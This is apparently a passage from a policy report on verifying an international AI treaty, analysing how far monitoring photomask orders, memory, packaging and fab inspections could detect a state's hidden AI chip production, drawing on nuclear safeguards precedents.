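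Networking may be a more lasting weakness. A state can replace switches and cables, but the speed of the links on the chip itself is fixed. Nvidia's standard H100 server connects eight chips directly, while its Blackwell racks connect 72. This matters most for running large models. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6 times, so each unit of computing supported about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier. Epoch AI's index accounts for memory and communication between chips, so counting operations alone probably understates how far a frozen design falls behind at this work.

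### Old accelerators still in use

However, accelerators have stayed useful for longer than many people expected. Epoch AI measured the time from a chip's release to the last model trained on it that was among the ten largest when published. For five designs from Nvidia's V100 onwards, the median was 3.9 years and the range was 2.3 to 4.5 years. The March 2025 study assumed that the last such model trained on the A100 had already appeared.

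The A100 remained in demand for other work. The cloud company CoreWeave has signed a contract for A100s that runs into 2029, nine years after their launch, according to Tom's Hardware's *CoreWeave proves Nvidia's aging AI GPUs from 2020 can generate profit*. The investor Michael Burry had argued that cloud companies were overstating their profits by assuming that chips last five or six years. In CoreWeave's *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2026), its chief executive said that older chips were renting for as much as they did years ago, or more. CoreWeave has an interest in saying this, but a signed contract is stronger evidence than a forecast.

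The H100 has a similar record. Four years after its release, customers were using it to run models, train small and medium-sized ones and adapt existing ones, at about half the rent of a B200. 星島日報's *英偉達股價腰斬 舊款芯片租金反升六成* (2026) reported in November that H100 rents had risen nearly 60 percent in a year, though some analysts thought tight credit might be the reason. Meanwhile, 财联社's *英伟达芯片租赁价据悉暴跌高达40%，“大空头”伯里：恐怕还要跌* (2026) reported that rents for some of Nvidia's newest chips on multi-year contracts had fallen by 30 to 40 percent within weeks, and attributed this partly to new US export controls that had left a surplus of chips in the country. Rents thus depend heavily on shortages and finance, so they are only a rough measure of how useful a chip is.

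They also describe chips that have already been bought, whereas a state with a frozen design has to keep making new copies of an old chip, which commercial buyers seldom want. According to Epoch AI's sales data, buyers spent $23 billion on new H100s and H200s in the third quarter of 2024 but only $0.6 billion in the last quarter of 2025, by which time Blackwell was widely available.

Buyers will accept much lower performance per dollar when the alternative is to go without. Nvidia designed the H20 for China to comply with US export controls, and customers spent over $18 billion on it in 2024 and 2025, although it offered only about a third of the H100's performance per dollar. The H20 runs models better than that ratio suggests because it has fast memory. A hidden programme would be in much the same position as the H20's buyers.

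### Better algorithms on the same chips

Researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing. Ho and colleagues estimated the gain at about sixfold a year in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025). *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three estimates under which the computing needed halves every six to eight months, a gain of about three to four times a year. *The Closing Window* cites estimates ranging from 3 to 60 times.

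Even the lowest of these rates is far more than the 1.4 times a year by which a frozen design falls behind in efficiency. A training run that needs 8,000 H100s for a year today would need about 300 after three years of threefold annual gains, or 37 if the gains were sixfold. Progress may not continue at such rates, but a frozen chip could become much more useful without any change to its masks.

Competitors would benefit from the same algorithms. Scher and Thiergart note that whoever has the most computing may still have the most capable models, so better algorithms do not close the gap between old and new hardware. Developers also tend to spend the savings. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of a given benchmark score had fallen, but the cost of running the benchmarks had stayed flat or risen because the best models had become larger and did more reasoning. A hidden programme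 trying to match the newest models would face the same rising demand for computing with slower chips, though training a model of today's strength would become easier every year.

### How Article VIII would change the comparison

All these gaps depend on the rest of the world continuing to improve its chips, which MIRI's draft treaty would restrict. Under *Article VIII*, "Restricted Research" includes advances in making AI chips and the design of faster or more efficient ones. An international body would classify each activity as banned or controlled, and controlled research could continue under monitoring. If this reduced the yearly gain in efficiency from 40 to 10 percent, a frozen design would be 1.6 times behind after five years, instead of 5.4. If all progress stopped, declared fabs would also be making frozen designs, and the gap would stay as it was when the treaty took effect.

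According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the computing used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. At that pace, a programme of constant size would fall behind by a factor of about 3,000 in five years, and better chips would account for only a small part of the difference. The draft treaty bans very large training runs, so a hidden programme would no longer have to keep up with this growth. Even with old chips, it could gain an advantage over states that complied.

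Article VIII also restricts research on algorithms, including any that makes developing or using AI more efficient. A state already hiding a fab would presumably ignore the restrictions, but it would have fewer new published methods to copy and would have to find more of its own. Barnett argues in *The Closing Window* that relatively few researchers can advance the frontier, so a government might struggle to recruit the best of them in secret. He also warns that restrictions on human researchers would be far less effective if AI systems could do the research themselves. A hidden programme with such a system could use its old chips to look for algorithms that would make them more productive.

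## What could inspectors still learn from watching masks?

Inspectors who watch mask orders have a good chance of noticing a fab developing a new process or chip design, but a poor chance of noticing one that keeps printing an old design. Counting existing masks would help them check declared fabs, though it could not prove that a state had hidden none before the count. A hidden programme still needs wafers, memory and packaging, even if it never changes its design.

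### Masks compared with inputs that a fab uses up

A fab reuses its masks, so demand for them rises mainly with new or revised designs, while demand for wafers, photoresist, gases and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) rises with output.

The table shows the difference for H100-sized chips made at a 20 percent yield in an optical-only fab. It assumes 100 masks per set, a mask life of 32,000 wafers and one spare copy of each mask.

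| Input | 100,000 accelerators | 1 million accelerators |
|---|---|---|
| Wafers for the logic dies | 8,000 | 80,000 |
| Coats of resist on those wafers | 800,000 | 8 million |
| HBM stacks | 400,000 | 4 million |
| Masks for the logic die | 200 | 400 |

A programme that makes ten times as many accelerators as another needs only twice as many masks, but ten times as much of everything else. If the masks lasted for 300,000 wafers, both programmes would need the same number.

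A state can also obtain all its masks before production starts, whereas it has to keep buying fresh resist. Inspectors who arrived in the third year might find no mask orders to examine, but the fab would still be receiving wafers and chemicals. But every chip factory buys these supplies, so a small extra amount is hard to notice.

### How likely are inspectors to notice an order?

Suppose that inspectors have the same probability *q* of noticing each mask transaction by a hidden programme, and that noticing one has no effect on the chance of noticing another. They miss all *n* transactions with probability (1 − *q*)ⁿ, so the probability of noticing at least one is

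$$P = 1 - (1 - q)^n$$

No published study estimates *q* for masks, so the values in the next table are only illustrations. Each row treats every mask as a separate transaction.

| Transactions | What they might be | q = 1% | q = 5% | q = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Replacements after accidents | 3% | 14% | 49% |
| 5 | Replacements and a small correction | 5% | 23% | 67% |
| 100 | One new optical-only mask set | 63% | 99% | over 99% |
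| 350 | Start-up of a new process | 97% | over 99% | over 99% |

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, offers a standard for comparison. According to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, it aims for a 90 to 95 percent chance of detecting a diversion of the most sensitive material from a declared facility. If mask inspectors had a 5 percent chance (*q*) of noticing each transaction, the programme would have to make 45 transactions for them to have a 90 percent chance of noticing at least one. If it made only five, they would need a 37 percent chance of noticing each one.

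The assumption of independence is weak. A fab may order a whole set from one mask shop, and inspectors may then notice or miss the entire order. The 100 masks then count as one transaction, and the chance of detection at *q* = 5 percent falls from 99 percent to 5 percent. A large order for advanced masks should be easier to notice than an order for a single plate, so the true figure is probably between the two.

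Inspectors may also have no view of the mask shop at all. If the probability of this is *b*, the formula becomes

$$P = (1 - b)\left(1 - (1 - q)^n\right)$$

With *b* at 30 percent, even 350 transactions give no more than a 70 percent chance of detection. More orders do not help inspectors who are looking in the wrong place, so access to the chipmakers' in-house mask shops is very important. Links between orders can also help inspectors, because several orders that seem harmless one at a time may look odd together.

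False alarms limit how high *q* can go. If mask shops made 50,000 legitimate advanced masks a year and inspectors wrongly flagged 1 percent of them, the inspectors would have to investigate 500 false alarms a year. A hidden programme that made five transactions in its whole life would, at *q* = 5 percent, produce an average of 0.25 genuine alarms in total.

### What new orders could reveal

Inspectors have their best opportunity when a fab starts up a new process, because it goes through several rounds of test masks before its chips work. On the earlier assumptions, an average start-up takes 350 masks over a year or more. The separate rounds give inspectors several chances, even if they see each round as a single transaction. They have no such opportunity if the hidden line copies a process that a declared fab has already developed.

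A change of design is also fairly visible, because it requires a new set of masks. A state that kept its old design for fear of discovery would give up computing power even if inspectors never found anything.

Freezing a design for five years roughly halves the computing a programme can do, a modest loss by the standard Scher and Thiergart set for verification. They assume a state might spend billions of dollars on evading an agreement, so they want verification to make violations several orders of magnitude more costly, for example by making a banned training run take over 100 times as long. They add that weaker measures can still be useful in combination.

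Replacements and duplicates are much harder to interpret. If an EUV mask lasts for 40,000 to 200,000 wafers, a declared EUV fab that prints 480,000 wafers a year of one design needs 3 to 12 copies of each mask every year. An inspector who found two extra copies would have no reason for suspicion unless the fab had shared its own records of mask wear. Orders for EUV pellicles would not show whether the extra copies were needed, because pellicle lifetimes are just as uncertain.

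### Treating masks as a stock

A register of transfers, such as the one Al Ramiah and colleagues propose, would record a mask when it was sold and again if it moved. Masks that a fab already owned when the treaty took effect might never appear in it. Inspectors could fill this gap by counting existing masks at that time and again at intervals.

Nuclear safeguards already work this way. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) describes the physical inventory listing, in which a facility records its nuclear material by type, quantity, form and location. The IAEA checks the list and calculates whether all the material is accounted for. Krawec suggests a similar inventory of hardware in AI data centres but rates its present feasibility as low, because it would require a central body that could demand the information. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues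 would create such a body.

Applied to masks, the calculation is simple:

$$\text{masks now} = \text{masks at last count} + \text{masks received} - \text{masks sent away or destroyed}$$

Masks are easier to account for than uranium in one respect, because they are separate objects that inspectors can count. A fab that declares 3,000 masks should have exactly 3,000, whereas nuclear accounts rarely balance exactly because uranium sticks to pipes and measurements of it are uncertain.

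Serial numbers would help inspectors tell the masks apart. The United States and the Soviet Union used them to track missiles, and the IAEA uses them for nuclear fuel assemblies. A printed number is easy to copy, though, so inspectors would want a feature that is difficult to counterfeit. They could use a mask's own pattern of tiny defects, which fabs already map when they inspect the mask. Cleaning and repair alter the defects, so the fab would have to update the map each time.

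Inspectors could check a random sample of masks instead of every one. If 100 of the 3,000 entries on a fab's list were false, a random check of about 70 masks would have a 90 percent chance of including at least one of them. If only one entry were false, inspectors would have to check 2,700 masks to have the same chance of finding it. But a single missing mask matters less than a missing set, because one mask cannot print a chip.

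The same fact would make sealing cheaper. If the treaty stopped production of a design, inspectors could seal only the masks for a few of its finest layers in dry storage, because the fab could not print the design without them. Nuclear inspectors use seals and cameras to check that nobody has opened a container, so that the last count of its contents still holds. The method works only if the inspectors have found all the spare copies of the sealed masks.

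Destroying the masks is more final, but a mask shop can make new ones from the same data. The state would have to order them, which would give inspectors up to 100 new transactions to notice. Destruction is therefore most useful when inspectors also watch the mask shops.

In a declared fab, inspectors could also compare the scanners' records of masks loaded and wafers exposed with the number of chips the fab reports. Counting only finished chips would not be enough. At a fab that prints 84,000 wafers of AI chips a year, the rate that Morgan Stanley forecast for SMIC in 2025, a hidden programme of 8,000 wafers over five years would take 1,600 a year. If the good chips from those wafers disappeared, a true yield of 30 percent would look like 29.4 percent, a change too small to tell from ordinary variation.

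Inspectors would do better to follow each wafer from the start of production to packaging or destruction, including the wafers the fab scraps. They would also need their own cameras or counters, since the fab controls the scanner's records.

### Why an initial count could miss hidden masks

A state that expected a treaty could set masks aside before inspectors' first count. *The Closing Window* warns that governments might stockpile computing hardware ahead of a ban, and a mask set costs far less than a large stock of chips. Judging by the history of nuclear safeguards, this would be hard to rule out.

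Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the IAEA has to verify that a state's declaration is both correct and complete, as UNIDIR's *IAEA Mechanisms to Ensure Compliance with NPT Safeguards* (2020) explains. Inspectors examine the declared items to check that the declaration is correct, but they also have to look for items the state left out to check that it is complete.

South Africa was an unusually favourable case. It signed a safeguards agreement in September 1991 and let an IAEA team visit every site the team asked to see. The team audited records from the fifteen-year life of a plant that had made highly enriched uranium, and compared the plant's declared production with data such as electricity consumption. The uranium balances of two enrichment plants showed apparent discrepancies, which the team thought might come from poor measurement. The IAEA's *South Africa's Nuclear Capabilities*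 (1992) found no evidence that the inventory was incomplete.

Six months later, President de Klerk announced that South Africa had built and then destroyed nuclear devices. In a 1995 article in the IAEA's bulletin, von Baeckmann, Dillon and Perricos describe how the agency then added weapons experts to its team and began investigating the former programme. The audit had not uncovered the weapons programme, even with good access and a cooperative government. The announcement alone did not prove the uranium count wrong, because the devices no longer existed.

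Mask inspectors could borrow some of the methods the IAEA team used in South Africa. Electron-beam machines write advanced masks slowly, so inspectors could compare a machine's running hours with the number of masks the shop declared, but they would need old records. Safeguards agreements require states to keep records for only five years, and the IAEA team was fortunate that South Africa had kept many from the 1970s. An AI treaty could require mask shops to preserve their records from the day negotiations began.

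North Korea's first declaration, in 1992, failed a similar test. The IAEA found that the declared plutonium did not match the nuclear waste, which suggested that the country had produced more plutonium than it declared. North Korea refused access to two suspected waste sites. In January 1993 an IAEA mission told the government that the agency could not verify that the declaration was correct, or assess whether it was complete, without clarification.

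Inspectors could detect that mismatch because making plutonium leaves waste with a distinctive composition. Uranium also leaves traces, and the IAEA found man-made uranium particles at three undeclared sites it visited in Iran in 2019 and 2020. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) linked two of those sites, along with another location, to an undeclared nuclear programme that had run until the early 2000s. A mask in a box leaves no such traces. The nearest equivalent is a chip found outside the declared supply, because its layers reproduce the mask patterns. But by the time inspectors find such a chip, the hidden fab is already producing.

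Nuclear inspectors have also missed whole facilities. Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria all built secret ones while under ordinary safeguards, which concentrated on declared sites. According to the IAEA, the Iraqi case eventually made governments willing to give inspectors more latitude, though some at first still thought that inspectors should check declarations and not go on "fishing expeditions" for undeclared material. The agency later introduced the Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives inspectors access to many more places. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* finds no known major failure under this stronger system, but concludes that the IAEA depends on tips from national intelligence agencies to find secret sites. Inspectors looking for hidden masks would probably depend on such tips even more.

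Even with the protocol, the IAEA can take years to determine whether a country's declarations are complete. When it is satisfied that they are, it states that all of the country's nuclear material remains in peaceful use. Otherwise, it can vouch only for the declared material. According to an EU statement in June 2026, the agency had reached the fuller conclusion for 75 states and was still evaluating 63 others that had the protocol in force.

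A verified list of sealed masks would also go out of date if inspectors lost access, as has happened with nuclear material. In June 2026 the IAEA (2026) reported that it had been unable to verify 440 kilograms of Iran's highly enriched uranium for a year.

An initial count can still reduce the suspicion that a state has hidden a mask set, though it can't remove it. Suppose inspectors think there is a 10 percent chance of a hidden set, and that a thorough audit would find a hidden set half the time. If the audit finds nothing, the chance falls to 0.05 / 0.95, or about 5 percent.

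### Could a hidden fab exist at all?

The value of mask monitoring also depends on whether a state could run a hidden fab. Scher and Thiergart wrote in 2024 that building a chip supply chain in secret "appears very difficult", and that international rules with whistleblower programmes might be enough to detect one. They note that advanced chip production depends on scarce experts, whose movements other governments could follow.

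If they are right, mask monitoring adds little protection against a separate hidden factory, because the factory would probably fail or be discovered for other reasons. Scher and Thiergart rate tracking raw materials and parts as only moderately feasible. They doubt that the materials are specific enough to AI and leave the details to later work. Their doubt applies less to masks than to silicon or gases, since the pattern on a mask can identify an accelerator. But inspectors would have to see the pattern, which chip designers would want to keep secret.

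Koopmanschap and Barten also think covert frontier fabs are infeasible for now, but they expect this obstacle to weaken if dangerous AI systems come to need less computing, because a smaller and simpler fab would then be enough. They think such a fab would still be easier to find than the small data centres that could use its chips, so detection of hidden data centres would fail before controls on fabs did.

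If they are right, masks become more worth monitoring in the long run. The chips for a year-long training run of 10²⁵ operations come from only 42 wafers at a 30 percent yield, but an optical-only fab would still need 100 masks to print them. As programmes shrink, wafer and memory purchases become too small to notice, while the first mask set stays the same size. But a state that needed less computing might use an older kind of chip, which would require fewer masks, and more common ones.

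*The Closing Window* expresses more confidence in tracking new chips than in finding existing ones, as long as the supply chain stays concentrated. It notes that new manufacturing methods have historically taken decades to mature. Each additional company that could make advanced masks would be another place to inspect.

These authors largely agree about the present and differ mainly in how long they expect the obstacles to last. Even if their doubts about secret factories are right, a declared fab could still contain a hidden line, so inspectors would gain more from access to declared fabs than from watching mask orders worldwide.

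### Checks that a frozen design does not evade

The next table shows what a programme of 100,000 accelerators would still need from other parts of the supply chain if it never changed its chip design.

| Check | What the programme needs | Main weakness of the check |
|---|---|---|
| Scanners | At least one optical scanner for about 18 months | Many are already in use, including in China |
| Memory | 400,000 HBM stacks | Some accelerators use ordinary memory |
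| Packaging | At least 100,000 packaged chips | Some packaging takes place outside the main supplier |
| Fab inspection | 8,000 wafers on a production line | Inspectors must know about the fab and have lasting access |

Fabs buy scanners rarely and use them for years, as they do masks. But scanners are much larger and need regular servicing and parts, so they are harder to hide and to keep running without help. Controls on EUV scanners do not cover a fab that uses older machines, however, and a count of scanners would not expose a hidden production line that shared the declared scanners.

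HBM is a better measure of output. If the programme received its 400,000 stacks in lots of 1,000, it would take 400 deliveries. If inspectors had an independent 1 percent chance of noticing each delivery, they would have a 98 percent chance of noticing at least one. A state could avoid this check by designing its accelerator for slower, ordinary memory.

Every accelerator also has to be packaged. Koopmanschap and Barten write that TSMC dominates the advanced packaging used for frontier chips and that no alternative matches its scale or yield. A hidden programme could accept a smaller scale and a lower yield, so TSMC's dominance is less of an obstacle to it than to a commercial competitor.

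Inspecting the fab itself is the broadest approach. Scher and Thiergart describe a combination of inspectors, cameras, employee interviews and inventory audits. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* rates how ready such measures are. According to the paper, there is no technological obstacle to watching for the construction of new fabs or verifying that a fab has shut down, but inspecting working fabs and controlling equipment and materials would require significant effort.

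Inspectors at a fab would have to follow production inside the building as well as watch the gates. For some treaties, American and Soviet monitors lived beside missile factories in each other's countries and checked vehicles large enough to carry a banned missile. Wafers and chips are small enough to carry out in a bag, so checking only large vehicles could miss them.

Mask monitoring improves the chance of detection most when the other checks are poor. Suppose fab inspection has a 60 percent chance of exposing a hidden programme, memory tracking 50 percent and mask monitoring 20 percent. If they work independently, the first two have a combined chance of 80 percent (1 − 0.4 × 0.5), and mask monitoring raises this to 84 percent. If fab inspection and memory tracking had only a 20 percent chance each, mask monitoring would raise the total from 36 to 49 percent. These gains would disappear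 if a state expelled the inspectors, because all three checks would then fail.
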